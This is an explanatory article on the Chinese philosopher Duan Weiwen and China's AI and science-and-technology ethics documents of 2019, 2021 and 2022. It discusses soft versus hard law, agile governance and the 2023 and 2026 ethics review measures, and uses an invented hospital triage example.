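# Duan Weiwen on China's AI ethics norms and science and technology ethics governance

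## Duan Weiwen and the three documents he comments on

Duan Weiwen (段伟文) is a Chinese philosopher of science and technology who works on the ethics of information technology, big data and artificial intelligence. He is a professor at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), the state's research academy for the social sciences and humanities. Between 2019 and 2022, Chinese authorities issued three documents on how researchers and companies should behave: a short list of principles for AI, a longer code of ethical norms for AI, and a policy on the ethics of science and technology as a whole. The three differ considerably in who issued them and in the possible consequences of ignoring them.

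### Career and writings

Duan has a bachelor's degree in physics from Central China Normal University and a master's and a doctorate in the philosophy of science and technology from Renmin University of China, according to *Weiwen Duan*, a Berggruen Institute profile that accompanied his fellowship there. At CASS he directs the Institute of Philosophy's department of philosophy of science and technology and the Research Center for Science, Technology and Society. He has been a visiting scholar at Oxford, the Colorado School of Mines and the University of Pittsburgh.

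He also sits on the editorial boards of two international journals, the *Journal of Information, Communication and Ethics in Society* and the *Journal of Responsible Innovation*. "Responsible innovation" is an academic programme based on the idea that researchers should think about the social effects of a technology while they are still developing it. The Chinese policy of 2022 uses the same phrase for one of its aims.

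Duan's interest in the ethics of digital technology long predates China's AI policy. His first two books were *Truss up Time: Technology and Life World* (2001) and *Ethical Reflection on Cyberspace* (2002). He later published *Acceptable Science* (2014), on the foundations of contemporary science, and *The Ethical Foundation of Information Civilization* (信息文明的伦理基础, Shanghai People's Press, 2020). He has also written a book chapter, *超越“知识—权力”结构的信息伦理反思* ("Reflections on information ethics beyond the knowledge–power structure"), which opens with the basic dimensions of "information space".

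From 2017 to 2022, the period in which all three documents appeared, he was chief researcher on a major project of China's national social science fund, a philosophical study of the "intelligence revolution" and of how deeply technology may reshape human beings. He also held a fellowship at the Berggruen Institute's China Center (2020–2021), where he studied the ethics of developing and deploying facial recognition. According to the Berggruen Institute, he planned to examine what China could learn from other societies' attitudes to the technology, draw on China's own cultural and philosophical background, and lead the drafting of a comprehensive report.

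### Did he help to write the documents?

Duan probably did not help draft the first document, the 2019 principles. They came from a committee of seven, and New America's *Translation* (2019), which introduces the text in English, lists all the members. Five came from universities and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, one from the retailer JD.com and one from the facial recognition company Megvii. Duan is not on the list. He could still have contributed, because people outside the committee appear to have had a say. The investor Kai-Fu Lee, for example, reportedly sent written recommendations to its first meeting. But nothing in the published account connects Duan with the drafting.

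There is less evidence of who worked on the 2021 norms and the 2022 policy. The science ministry's announcement of the norms, 科技部's *《新一代人工智能伦理规范》发布* (2021), describes three stages (research on special topics, drafting, and consultation) and credits no individuals. The 2022 policy went out for public comment as a draft dated 28 July 2021, AGORA's *Guiding Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (2021), so in principle anyone could have responded. The final version names two offices but no individual authors.

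Duan holds advisory positions that are not directly connected to these documents. He is a deputy chairman of the Committee of Big Data Experts of China. He is also named in a 2026 report on superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities) from Fudan University in Shanghai, published in English as Yang (2026), *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI*. The Chinese edition, 杨 (2026), *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对*, lists him in a group of nine that, judging by the order of the page, appears to be the panel of expert advisers. A separate group of twelve wrote the report, and Duan's listing as an adviser is not evidence that he shares their conclusions.

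Duan's employer, CASS, is one of the ten bodies that issued China's 2023 measures on ethics review, according to the notice reprinted in *科技伦理相关政策汇编*, a collection of policies on science and technology ethics. CASS's involvement is little evidence of what any one professor in its philosophy institute contributed. Duan is most safely described as an academic commentator who works at a state institution and has no documented role in any of the three texts.

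### Science and technology ethics, soft law and hard law

"Science and technology ethics" is a literal translation of 科技伦理. The 2022 Chinese policy, carried in full in 新华网's *中共中央办公厅 国务院办公厅印发《关于加强科技伦理治理的意见》* (2022), officially defines it as the values and rules of conduct that people should follow in scientific research, technical development and similar activities. "Ethics" here is closer to a professional code that institutions can write down, teach and check than to the branch of philosophy or matter of private conscience an English reader might expect.

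Lawyers call a code of this kind soft law if breaking it carries no legal penalty. Hard law consists of statutes and regulations that the state can enforce. In 沈 (2024), *论软法的实施机制*, Shen Kui, a law professor at Peking University, uses AI ethics norms to explain the difference. Shen argues that soft law binds by persuasion, and has a claim to be followed as long as it doesn't conflict with hard law and roughly matches what a society expects of the public good. The strength of that claim depends on the issuing body's standing, how widely people accept the good the rules aim at, and how much consultation went into them. Shen treats actual compliance as a separate question.

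Soft and hard law can also work in sequence. 曾, 梁 and 张 (2024), in *人工智能软法治理的优化进路*, argue that China should move from putting soft law first to using soft and hard law together. The three documents can be read as loosely following that sequence.

### The 2019 Principles

The Governance Principles for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence (the 2019 Principles) appeared on 17 June 2019. They were issued by the National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Expert Committee, which the Ministry of Science and Technology had set up that March under Xue Lan, a dean at Tsinghua University, to research policy recommendations and look for areas of international cooperation. The text consists of a preamble and eight one-paragraph principles, which DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) renders as harmony and friendliness; fairness and justice; inclusivity and sharing; respect for privacy;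 security and controllability; shared responsibility; open collaboration; and agile governance, meaning that rules and management should keep pace with the technology. The translation uses "secure/safe" in the fifth because the Chinese word 安全 covers protection against both attackers and accidents. The principles address everyone involved in AI development, in very general terms. They call for an accountability mechanism without creating one, and set no penalty for a developer who disregards them. They are a fairly weak form of soft law, in the sense used above. New America notes that a Beijing research academy had published its own AI principles three weeks earlier, and that an industry alliance had put out a draft pledge of self-discipline on 31 May.

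### The 2021 Norms

The same committee published the Ethical Norms for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence (the 2021 Norms) on 25 September 2021. Their opening lines present them as a detailed implementation of the 2019 Principles, and the layout is that of a legal text, with numbered articles under general provisions, norms for specific activities, and organisation and implementation. Article 3 sets six basic requirements, which CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), a translation by a research centre at Georgetown University, gives as advancing human welfare, promoting fairness and justice, protecting privacy and security, assuring controllability and trustworthiness, strengthening accountability, and improving the cultivation of ethics. Eighteen specific requirements then follow for four kinds of activity:

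- management, which covers planning, policy, technical standards, the allocation of resources and supervision;
- research and development;
- supply, meaning the production, operation and sale of AI products and services;
- use, which includes purchase and consumption as well as operation.

Because the norms also cover management, they apply to officials who write AI policy or supervise companies, at least on paper. Some of the basic requirements are also much more concrete than anything in the 2019 text. Under the fourth, people have the right to refuse a service provided by AI, to withdraw from an interaction with it at any time, and to shut the system down. Under the fifth, humans always bear final responsibility. But CSET observes in its introduction that the document doesn't specify how to enforce the norms or mention any punishment for violating them.

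### The 2022 Opinions

The General Office of the Communist Party's Central Committee and the General Office of the State Council, China's cabinet, wrote the Opinions on Strengthening Science and Technology Ethics Governance (the 2022 Opinions), according to CSET's *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics*. The state news agency released the text on 20 March 2022. It covers all of science and lists AI, the life sciences and medicine among the fields that need particular attention. The version in AGORA's *Opinion on Strengthening Science and Technology Ethics Governance* (2022) has six parts: general requirements, ethical principles, the division of responsibilities, institutional safeguards, review and supervision, and education. The five ethical principles are: promote human well-being, respect the right to life, uphold fairness and justice, control risks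 reasonably, and be open and transparent. The second ranges from human dignity and personal privacy to the treatment of laboratory animals, which shows how broad the intended audience is. The remaining parts assign duties, including the duty of institutions to set up ethics review committees in sensitive fields.

The Opinions also list consequences for violations. Depending on the case, industry regulators, funding bodies or employers can order a researcher to correct the violation or stop the work, and can take back funding, revoke awards, cancel professional qualifications, or bar the person from state-funded projects for a period. Public employees face administrative punishment, and Party members face Party discipline. Suspected crimes are handled under criminal law.

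### Why the issuer matters

The expert committee behind the first two documents answers to a ministry. It can make recommendations, but neither text gives it any means of instructing a university, a company or another ministry. The two general offices speak for the top of the Party and the government, and every ministry and province ranks below them. They sent out the 2022 Opinions with a notice that required all regions and departments to implement them, as 新华网 reports. The Opinions also give orders to the expert committee's parent, the Ministry of Science and Technology, which has to run the secretariat of the National Committee for Ethics in Science and Technology. Local authorities and industry regulators must report to that national committee on their supervision.

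王 notes in *试论我国生物科技伦理治理现代化的问题和策略*, an article on the governance of biotechnology, that the Party's central commission for deepening reform reviewed and approved the guiding opinions. That approval also makes it hard for a ministry or a provincial government to treat them as optional.

The 2022 Opinions are still not a statute, because China's legislature did not pass them. Most of their sanctions apply "in accordance with laws and regulations", so they depend on other rules. The drafters evidently saw this as a gap, because the Opinions call for research on legislation during the 2021–2025 five-year plan and for turning important ethical norms into national law. The Opinions therefore fit neither of the two categories well. They carry real penalties for a Party member or the head of a state laboratory, but their force for a private firm with no public money depends much more on later rules.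 These include the 2023 Review Measures, which cite the Opinions and the Science and Technology Progress Law as part of their basis, and the AI-specific measures that China released in final trial form in April 2026, according to CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*.

This affects how to read any comment on "China's AI ethics norms", including Duan's. A remark that the norms carry no penalties is accurate for the 2019 and 2021 documents but would need qualifying for the 2022 one.

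### Duan's texts by date

The following dated texts by Duan are the closest to the three documents, but none is explicitly about any of the three.

- **2002:** *Ethical Reflection on Cyberspace*, seventeen years before the 2019 Principles.
- **2020:** *The Ethical Foundation of Information Civilization*, which came out after the 2019 Principles and before the other two documents.
- **November 2022:** a statement for the World Internet Conference, an annual gathering hosted by China, printed in China Daily's *Quotable quotes from tech moguls at 2022 World Internet Conference* (2022).

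The last is the only one that came after all three documents. In it Duan says that data and algorithms have brought "many unprecedented value conflicts and ethical choices", and calls for dialogue across disciplines and cultures about the values that should underlie digital technology and AI. He speaks of making technology a "force for good". The 2022 Opinions have a very similar slogan (科技向善), but the phrase is too common for the similarity to prove much. He mentions none of the three documents in the statement, and does not discuss penalties, review committees or the revision of rules.

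## Ethical norms as soft law, and agile governance

In *Building a Robust and Agile Framework for AI Ethics and Governance* (2020), Duan argues that AI needs ethical rules people can apply in practice and governance that adapts as the technology changes. The essay is closer to the subject of the three documents than any text listed above. The journal *Studies on Science Popularization* (科普研究) received it on 31 October 2019, about four months after the 2019 Principles came out, and published it in a roundtable on 20 June 2020.

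An English version may also have appeared in *AI Governance in 2019*, a collection from the Shanghai Institute for Science of Science, though neither Lanteigne (2020), in *Research summary*, nor SHINE's *Shanghai institute releases major report on AI* mentions Duan. The collection, with 44 short articles by 50 experts, gives a fair idea of the debate at the time. According to Lanteigne, many of the contributors remarked on how many sets of AI principles already existed and saw governments moving slowly towards firmer policy.

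### Duan's argument

Many countries have national AI strategies, and people everywhere now worry about the ethical risks, but Duan thinks a single global framework would be difficult to build because social conditions and cultures vary so much. He writes that China is generally more optimistic about what AI will do for the economy, companies and individuals.

Duan then warns that the risks are still real, and that they create a "double anxiety" among users and developers. Ordinary users enjoy the conveniences of AI but fear that someone will abuse their personal data, or that an algorithm will make decisions about them that they can't understand. Developers worry that without ethical regulation, they may face serious consequences from risks that nobody warned them about.

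His remedy is to build trust in AI and carry out "technical-ethical" assessment and correction, which presumably means checking a system for ethical as well as technical faults and fixing them. He also wants a "robust and practicable" framework, and agile governance that takes account of AI's effects on society, its compatibility with the rest of the world and the baseline of maintaining peace.

The abstract doesn't define "robust". Engineers use the word for a system that keeps working when conditions change, and Duan pairs it with "practicable", which suggests rules that are stable and usable. This is in slight tension with "agile", because developers who fear unexpected costs want rules stable enough to plan around. One solution is to keep the principles fixed and revise the detailed requirements under them, which is roughly how the 2021 Norms relate to the 2019 Principles.

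The abstract also does not make clear who should do the assessing. Developers are the obvious candidates because they can correct the system. But users who fear opaque algorithms have little reason to believe a company's assessment of its own product, so a mechanism for trust would probably need someone from outside the company.

### What norms without penalties can do

Duan's description of developers suggests a reason for them to want and follow norms even if nobody enforces them. A company that fears being blamed later would like to know now what people will expect of it. Under the 2021 Norms, for example, people should be able to refuse an AI service. A designer who reads that can add a way to reach a person before the complaints start.

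The same norm offers much less to the other anxious group, those who worry about careless or dishonest companies, because nothing happens under the 2021 Norms to a company that ignores them. Unenforced norms therefore seem to address only half of the double anxiety. This is an inference from Duan's argument, since his abstract doesn't use the term "soft law". No comment by him on the 2021 Norms or the 2022 Opinions is readily available either, although he may well have made one.

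Other Chinese scholars argue directly for soft law. 曾, 梁 and 张 argue that the risks of AI spread quickly and are hard to predict, while hard law responds slowly and is too rigid about whom and what it covers. In their view, soft law leaves room to experiment and lets many parties take part. *人工智能领域中软法治理的国际实践与中国思索* (2026), an article on soft law for AI in China and abroad, adds that such rules cost less to write, give the industry more freedom to develop and make international cooperation easier.

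Speed is a weaker argument for soft law than it looks. China's internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and issued the final, binding rules in July. A government that can issue binding rules this quickly has less need of soft law as a stopgap, though soft law may still be better when nobody yet knows what a good rule would look like.

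### Agile governance in the official texts

All three documents use the term 敏捷治理 (agile governance), but with different emphases.

| Document | Aim | Means |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 Principles, eighth principle | Find and resolve risks in good time while AI develops | Better technical tools and management; principles applied throughout a product's life cycle; research on the risks of more advanced AI |
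| 2021 Norms, Article 5 | Healthy and sustainable development of AI | Understanding AI's potential and limits; continual improvement of governance; realistic planning that doesn't chase quick results |
| 2022 Opinions, governance requirements | Respond quickly and flexibly to ethical challenges | Early warning and tracking of risks; timely changes to governance methods and ethical norms |

The eighth principle of 2019 begins with the statement that governance should respect "the underlying principles of AI development", in China Daily's English text. This cautious opening reads as a warning to regulators as much as to companies. The principle calls for improvements to tools, management and the governance system. The 2022 Opinions go further and treat the ethical norms themselves as adjustable. The last article of the 2021 Norms similarly allows for revision as society and AI develop. None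 of the three documents sets a deadline for revisions or specifies how serious a risk must be before someone has to act.

Of the three official clauses, only the 2019 one discusses future, more advanced AI. Duan's conditions for agile governance include a baseline of maintaining peace and compatibility with other countries. None of the official clauses sets either condition, though the 2019 Principles and the 2022 Opinions both discuss international cooperation elsewhere.

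### From a warning sign to a revised rule

The 2022 Opinions outline a procedure in which government departments are to get universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies to monitor ethical risks, follow new technologies, assess possible conflicts and propose responses. These institutions also have the main responsibility for reviewing research, as CSET notes, and the science ministry oversees the system.

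Suppose a company sells software that can copy a person's voice from a short recording. The warning sign might be reports from banks about customers who sent money to a fake relative. The company, or a department that supervises it, would then assess whether the existing norms cover the problem. They might find that the norms require the company to tell listeners that a voice is artificial, but not to get consent from the person whose voice is copied. The body that issued the norms would add a consent requirement, companies would change their products, and someone would have to check whether the fraud had declined or the fraudsters had switched to another tool.

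This could go wrong in several places. The company may be the first to see the warning sign, and it has a commercial reason to keep quiet. An assessment takes time, and the software keeps spreading while it is under way. If the revised norm is soft law, a company can ignore it as easily as it ignored the old one. Agile governance mostly helps with the delay in writing rules and does much less about concealment or disobedience.

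China revises some of its guidance quickly. In May 2026 a national standards committee released the Ethics-Safety Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications 1.0 (Jiang and Shi, 2026, *China promotes human-centered AI governance*). The version number suggests the committee expects to write later versions. The same committee had published an AI safety framework in September 2024 and a second version a year later. Technical guidance like this is probably easier to update than a statement of principles from a ministry's expert committee, let alone a policy from the Party's top leaders.

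Supporters of agile governance in China generally still think some rules should be firm and lasting. In a March 2026 interview in China Daily, one of them compared governance to "putting up road signs" and "installing guardrails", and called for clear red lines for safety. A member of the national AI governance committee, writing in China Daily in November 2022, described a position paper that would put principles, norms, standards and laws under one agile approach. The writer also thought countries should adapt this mix to their own history and political system, which is close to Duan's starting point.

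### Shen Kui's "deficit of effect"

Shen poses the most serious challenge to soft law in this area, finding that AI ethics norms suffer a "deficit of effect" (实效赤字): there are many of them, but people don't reliably follow them. Shen attributes this partly to the norms themselves, which are not mandatory, are written in abstract and vague language, and are scattered, disorderly and overlapping. Another cause is that the people and organisations that are supposed to comply have too little motive to do so voluntarily, and many believe that AI development will override any attempt to restrain it. Shen also lists a "compliance paradox" and a difficulty from social systems theory, according to which business, science and politics each follow their own logic and are hard to steer from outside.

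Most of this fits the 2019 Principles well. "Harmony and friendliness" is so vague that a developer could satisfy almost any reading of it. The 2021 Norms are less vague but just as voluntary. Overlap is also a problem, since by mid-2019 China already had principles from a Beijing academy, a draft industry pledge and a 2018 white paper on standards with three ethical considerations of its own. Agile governance could easily make this worse. If every new risk produces another guideline and nobody withdraws the old ones, a small company will struggle to tell which text applies to it.

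The lack of motive is a more direct problem for Duan, because the developers he describes are worried and ought to welcome guidance. Perhaps they do welcome it and still don't follow it. The consequences Duan has in mind for ignoring a norm are uncertain and in the future, while a delayed launch sets a company back immediately. A company might also reasonably expect its competitors to ignore the same norm.

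Shen doesn't conclude that soft law is useless. It's quick to write, adapts to different settings, allows cooperative experiments, puts some pressure on companies in practice and works across borders. For it to have more effect, Shen identifies six supporting mechanisms, drawn from empirical research:

- organisations with the job of putting the norms into practice;
- pressure to comply;
- incentives to comply;
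- technical methods for carrying out ethical requirements;
- benchmarks;
- interaction between soft law and hard law.

Shen describes these as indirect ways of implementing soft law. Shen says they work best when shared values align with economic interests, and when people have their own reasons to comply as well as outside pressure.

Duan's essay came out four years before Shen's article, so it can't be a reply, and no later answer by him is readily available. But he anticipates some of Shen's points. "Technical-ethical" correction looks a lot like Shen's technical methods, and trust could serve as an incentive, though only if customers prefer companies they trust and can tell which ones deserve it. Duan says users find algorithmic decisions opaque, which suggests they can't tell, at least without benchmarks or an outside inspector. His abstract doesn't mention penalties or other outside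 pressure on a company that decides it can do without trust.

### Conflicting incentives

*Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, a report from MERICS, a German think tank that specialises in China, makes the more political criticism that China's AI principles conflict with the incentives of the state and of companies. Both the principles and the incentives go back to China's 2017 national AI plan. The plan aimed to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. It also called for an ethical framework for cooperation between humans and machines, and for codes of conduct for the people who design AI products.

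Facial recognition, which Duan studied at the Berggruen Institute, shows how the conflict might work. A police force that buys a camera network usually wants wide coverage, and the supplier wants the contract. Neither gains anything from a privacy norm that would make the network smaller. Megvii, which sells facial recognition, had a seat on the committee that issued the 2019 Principles. The company risked little by supporting a document with no penalties, though its seat doesn't show that it weakened the text.

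This objection is harder for Duan to answer than the deficit of effect. The double anxiety he describes is that of users and developers, and his abstract leaves out the state as a buyer and user of AI. A developer whose main customer is the government may have little to fear from public distrust, and revising the norms more often wouldn't change that.

Companies can also use norms as advertising. An editor's note in the *Journal of Dialectics of Nature* introduces a paper by Yang Jin and Du Yanyong on "ethics washing", which they analyse in terms of hypocritical motives and false results. The editor supports ethical governance and expects it to remain important for a long time because it is more flexible than law. That flexibility presumably also makes it easier for companies to claim they comply.

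In 江 (2025), *分布式 AI治理* ("Distributed AI governance"), the economist Jiang Xiaojuan agrees that incentives are the problem but blames centralised regulation. Jiang argues that governments keep restating their consensus on AI with little result. Regulators understand particular uses of AI far less well than the organisations involved, and the commercial motives for developing AI are much stronger than the administrative motives for governing it. Jiang would rather let willing organisations form communities that follow common rules, with technical safeguards so that members can trust one another. Reputation, competition and the opinion of fellow engineers would encourage others to join. This is a more developed version of Duan's idea of trust, and it has the same weakness in dealing with companies that don't want to join. Jiang accepts that public authorities must still deal with serious harms.

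### Combining soft and hard law

Most of these writers favor combining soft law with hard law. 曾, 梁 and 张 think that soft law lacks authority and that nobody supervises how it is carried out. They propose better drafting procedures, guarantees that someone will implement the norms, and hard law to support them. The 2026 article on soft law proposes that soft and hard law adjust to each other over time.

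China may already rely on hard law more than the attention to its ethical principles suggests. Before the 2023 rules on generative AI, the internet regulator and several ministries issued binding rules on recommendation algorithms in December 2021 and on "deep synthesis", which covers deepfakes and other synthetic media, in 2022. These rules make it difficult to describe China's approach as mainly voluntary, although they don't show how strictly officials enforce them.

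Some of the ethical norms are becoming binding procedure through the 2023 Review Measures and the 2026 AI Measures, which China Daily's *Ethical oversight aims at AI for common good* (2026) praised for giving clear guidance on reviewing AI. Binding procedure gives the worried developers Duan describes more certainty about what they must do before a project starts. It also makes agility harder, because ministries have to agree on any change, and institutions that have just trained a committee to follow one version will not be keen on another the next year.

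## Embedding ethics in research and development, and ethics review

Ethics review gives institutions more direct control over developers than any other instrument in the three documents, because a committee can refuse a project before it starts or stop one under way. Duan argues for dealing with ethical problems early, but no comment by him on review committees is readily available, so what he would expect of them is partly guesswork.

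### Duan's case for acting early

Duan gave his reasons in a talk at a forum in Hangzhou, probably in June 2021, judging by the events the speakers discussed. He began with "culture lag", the American sociologist William Ogburn's term for what happens when machines and other material culture change faster than the laws, ethics and beliefs that regulate them. According to the Berggruen Institute's account of the forum, *Ethics in Digital Governance*, Duan thought the ethics of science and technology should focus on whether people can reduce harm before technology, law and ethics settle into a new normal. He mentioned a woman who leapt out of a ride-hailing vehicle, a tragedy he attributed to a lack of trust between her and the driver. A company that considers such mistrust when designing its app could add an alarm button before the first accident.

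Some of the harms he described are also hard to undo. Duan called data our new "skin", which picks up traces from every contact with a place or person. He used the term "data scar" for an unfavourable or suspicious trace that nobody can remove. Systems can also draw false conclusions from data. If more men than women watch Argentine football, for example, a system will probably class a woman who watches it as male. Duan also questioned "possibility management", his term for deciding people's present and future opportunities from past data. An inference from the talk is that data scars strengthen the case for acting early, because fixing a system later does little for the people it has already marked.

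Duan (2025), in *Deep-Seated Ethical Risks in Frontier Science and Technology and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies*, applies a similar argument to AI and the life sciences together. One of the article's keywords is "deep technological application", probably his translation of 深度科技化, a term in the title of his national research project. It roughly means that technology has become part of how people and institutions work, so a new technology changes the whole system around it, and the risks are structural. For example, a hospital, an insurer and an employer might each buy a scoring system that looks reasonable by itself, but the same data scar could count against one person in all three. A committee that examined only one of the systems would not notice this.

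Duan proposes to deal with such risks in advance. He wants ethical boundaries for scientific inquiry, suitable ethical and legal thresholds, open and comprehensive governance, better public understanding of ethics, and proportionality, which presumably means matching the restrictions to the risk. He also describes ethical norms as "provisional working assumptions" that the groups concerned keep updating. In the abstract, he writes that China's ethical governance is "progressing at the institutional level", but he names no document there. This is the closest he comes to assessing the review system.

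Acting early is difficult because developers know little about a product's effects at the start of a project, when they can still change the design cheaply. By the time they know more, customers depend on the product and changes are far more expensive. Treating norms as provisional helps a bit, because nobody has to get them right the first time, but someone then has to check the systems built under the old assumptions.

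Another speaker at the forum, the roboticist Chen Xiaoping, disagreed about where ethics should begin. Chen argued that AI research and its direct results, such as a deep learning algorithm, are usually value-neutral but the products developers make with them are not, so regulators should treat research and applications differently. This is plausible for a new way of training a neural network, but much less so for facial recognition, where researchers may collect images of thousands of people's faces long before anyone has a product to sell. Chen also thought that adding ethical constraints to commercial innovation could solve simple problems such as data security, but not deeper conflicts between commerce and ethics. If so, embedding ethics in development will have little effect on a product whose business model itself conflicts with ethics.

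### Ethics across the life cycle

The official texts are closer to Duan than to Chen on this. The 2021 Norms aim to build ethics into the entire life cycle of AI, and in CSET's translation they cover scientific research as well as technical and product development. Developers therefore have to follow the basic requirements from the start, such as respecting people's right to know about and consent to the use of their personal information, and keeping AI under human control. They must also define who is responsible for what and practise "self-reflection and self-discipline" at every stage.

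The 2022 Opinions make "ethics first" (伦理先行) a requirement of governance. They call for preventing problems at the source, applying ethical requirements throughout research and development, and pursuing responsible innovation. Duan, who sits on the board of the *Journal of Responsible Innovation*, is unlikely to object to this wording. However, the clause doesn't explain how a laboratory should meet these requirements. Wang Fei, who wrote about Germany's ethics committees in a Chinese science foundation journal in 2023, pointed out that the Opinions gave guidance on committees but left several practical questions open, including the standards for setting them up, how they should operate, and how authorities should register and supervise them.

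### The 2023 Review Measures

Ten bodies, including Duan's employer CASS, answered most of those questions in the 2023 Review Measures, which took effect on 1 December that year. Organisations that work in AI, medicine, the life sciences and similar fields must set up a committee if their research touches on ethically sensitive areas. The measures don't define "sensitive", so a company has some room to decide that its work doesn't qualify. Other organisations can set up a committee if they need one, or commission a qualified committee elsewhere.

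A committee needs at least seven members, including technical specialists, experts in ethics or law, people of different sexes and people from outside the organisation. At least five must attend a review meeting, and two-thirds of those present must agree on a decision. The committee normally has 30 days to approve the project, approve it with changes, ask for changes and another review, or refuse it.

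For every project, the committee asks whether the work has scientific and social value, whether the benefits justify the risks, and whether the plans for controlling those risks would work. For projects with data and algorithms, it also checks that:

- the collection, storage and use of data follow the national rules on data security and personal information;
- the design and use of algorithms, models and systems are fair, transparent, reliable and controllable;
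- the risk assessment and emergency plans are reasonable, and users have adequate protection.

Some projects then need a second review by outside experts. The measures list seven kinds of project, three of which directly concern AI or other software: systems combining humans and machines that strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health; algorithms and applications that can mobilise public opinion or guide social consciousness; and highly autonomous decision systems for situations with risks to safety or health. A local authority or industry regulator appoints a panel of at least five experts, none of them from the committee that did the first review. The panel checks whether the committee's opinion follows the rules and makes sense given China's technological needs and stage of development. The last criterion could lead a panel to favour a risky project in a field where China wants to catch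 up.

In a 2024 commentary on the measures, Zhou Weijia, Sun Yue and Zhou Jiyin single out the list and the second review as new. Both fit Duan's 2025 proposals fairly well. The list works as a threshold, and the science ministry can change it when new risks appear. The measures are also somewhat proportionate, because two committee members can review a project by a simplified procedure if its risks are no greater than those of daily life or a health check-up.

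The item on public opinion overlaps with another of Duan's worries. He said in Hangzhou that the real challenge of platforms like Facebook was that they might discover ways to control human emotion and public opinion. But the list singles out the capacity to mobilise people, which concerns the state at least as much as users. CSET describes the reviews under the draft AI measures as checking that technology doesn't endanger lives or undermine "the Communist Party-led social order". A committee applying that standard could reject an application because it lets citizens organise, which wouldn't protect them against manipulation.

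### What the AI measures add

The 2026 AI Measures apply this system specifically to AI. Yao (2026), in *Guideline Released for Trustworthy AI*, reports that the industry ministry and nine other departments issued them, and that they support innovation in ethics review and the use of technical measures to prevent ethical risks. China Daily lists algorithmic discrimination, deepfakes and autonomous decision-making among the risks that prompted them. The August 2025 draft had eleven issuing bodies, so one seems to have dropped out. CASS was not among the eleven. English reports call the final version a guideline on "ethics review and service", while the draft's title mentioned only "management services". The details below come from the draft and may differ in the final version.

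| | 2023 Review Measures | August 2025 draft for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who must have a committee | Organisations in AI, medicine and similar fields whose research touches on sensitive areas | Organisations with "the necessary prerequisites" |
| Organisations without a suitable committee | Commission another qualified committee | Commission an ethics service centre |
| Possible decisions | Approve; approve with changes; review again after changes; refuse | Approve; review again after changes; refuse |
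| Appeals | No deadline | Three working days to appeal; seven for a new decision if the appeal is well founded |
| Projects that need a second review | Seven kinds across all fields | A separate list for AI |

The biggest change for developers is how much they have to explain. In their application, they would have to describe how the algorithms work, where the data came from, how they cleaned it, how they will test the system, and who is likely to use it. The risk assessment would have to cover misuse and abuse as well as the intended use. The committee would then look at fairness, control by users, transparency and traceability. Traceability means keeping logs so that an investigator can later find the stage at which something went wrong and who was responsible.

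In the Xinmin Evening News in October 2025, Dai Yibin, a philosopher at Shanghai University, interprets the draft as embedding ethics in both the organisation, where a committee gives guidance and training and follows the work, and the system itself, from data collection through design to daily operation. This reading describes well what the drafters wanted. It also shows how much they rely on the committee, which has to advise, teach and judge the same engineers.

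Service centres could help a small company that has no ethicist and can't easily recruit seven committee members. But the draft also allows authorities to have a centre organise second reviews. The 2023 rules on panels would still apply, including the ban on experts reviewing a project they have already judged, but a centre that depends on commissions from companies may be reluctant to criticise another centre's work.

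The draft also lets some providers of generative AI, recommendation algorithms and deepfake tools skip the second review. These providers may already have to register with the state or get its approval, and the exemption applies where compliance with ethics requirements is a condition of that approval. This avoids duplicate work, but some of the most widely used AI products might never go before an independent ethics panel. How well their ethics are examined would then depend on regulators who have many other things to check.

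### An illustration: a hospital's triage system

Suppose a hospital wants to develop software that decides the order in which emergency patients see a doctor, without a nurse confirming each decision. This invented example follows the 2023 Review Measures, with the draft's additions for AI.

The team first assesses the risks, using a method the hospital's committee has drawn up. It then applies to the committee with its research plan, funding sources, consent forms, emergency plan and a description of the algorithm and its data. The data includes missed appointments, because patients who miss them tend to do worse after treatment. The committee asks why patients miss them. Many live far away or can't leave work, and the software would put them further back in the queue for treatment. This is possibility management in Duan's sense, and the missed appointment is the data scar. The committee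 tells the team to remove this data, test the software separately on rural patients and give nurses a button to override it. The team makes the changes and the committee approves the project provisionally.

Because the software is highly autonomous and affects people's health, the hospital must now request a second review from the local health authority or the relevant ministry. The outside panel has 30 days to complete it, so the two reviews can take two months even without the changes. If two-thirds of all the panel's members agree, the committee can give final approval, and the hospital then has 30 days to record the project on a national platform. If the software already needs a state approval that covers ethics, the hospital may not need the panel.

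The committee then checks the project at least every six months, instead of the usual twelve. The project leader must report any change that could affect the risks, such as nurses overriding the software twice as often after the team retrains it on new data a year later. The committee can suspend the work. If there is a major change in risk, the project must go through both reviews again.

Early review helps in this case because removing one kind of data from a plan is easier than removing it from software that three hospitals already use. But the outcome depended on a committee member asking about missed appointments. The rules require someone to check for fairness, and a less curious committee could have seen that the team had tested for differences between men and women and asked nothing more.

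### Weak review, especially in companies

A survey suggests that many committees may not do so well. Xia Ting, Wang Liqi and Ge Haitao (2026), in *创新主体科技伦理治理能力建设*, surveyed 313 "innovation entities", the Chinese policy term for organisations that carry out research and innovation. They looked at five aspects of the organisations' capacity to govern ethics and found some progress, but also incomplete rules, ineffective ethics review, no regular system of education and training, and poor monitoring of risks as projects develop. Companies needed to improve most urgently.

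Organisations that answer a questionnaire about their own ethics have a reason to look good, so the real situation could be worse. But the survey covers science and technology in general, and it appeared in January 2026, three months before the final AI measures, so it can't show whether those measures have helped. Weak review and monitoring are still a bad combination for Duan's approach, which depends on people noticing new risks and updating their assumptions.

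Unsurprisingly, companies do worse. Hospitals have reviewed medical research for decades, and their staff understand the purpose of a review committee. A software company may release a new version every week, so a 30-day review probably seems to its engineers like a rule written for clinical trials.

### Formality and missing expertise

Critics of ethics committees doubt their independence and competence. The organisation under review pays for the committee, provides its office and staff, and is the first to investigate its own violations. The 2023 measures require the organisation to protect the committee's independence, and they set penalties for fraud, favouritism and neglect of duty. But if a committee held every meeting on time and asked only easy questions, the failure would be very hard to detect. Such review is a more organised form of the "ethics washing" that Yang Jin and Du Yanyong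 analyse.

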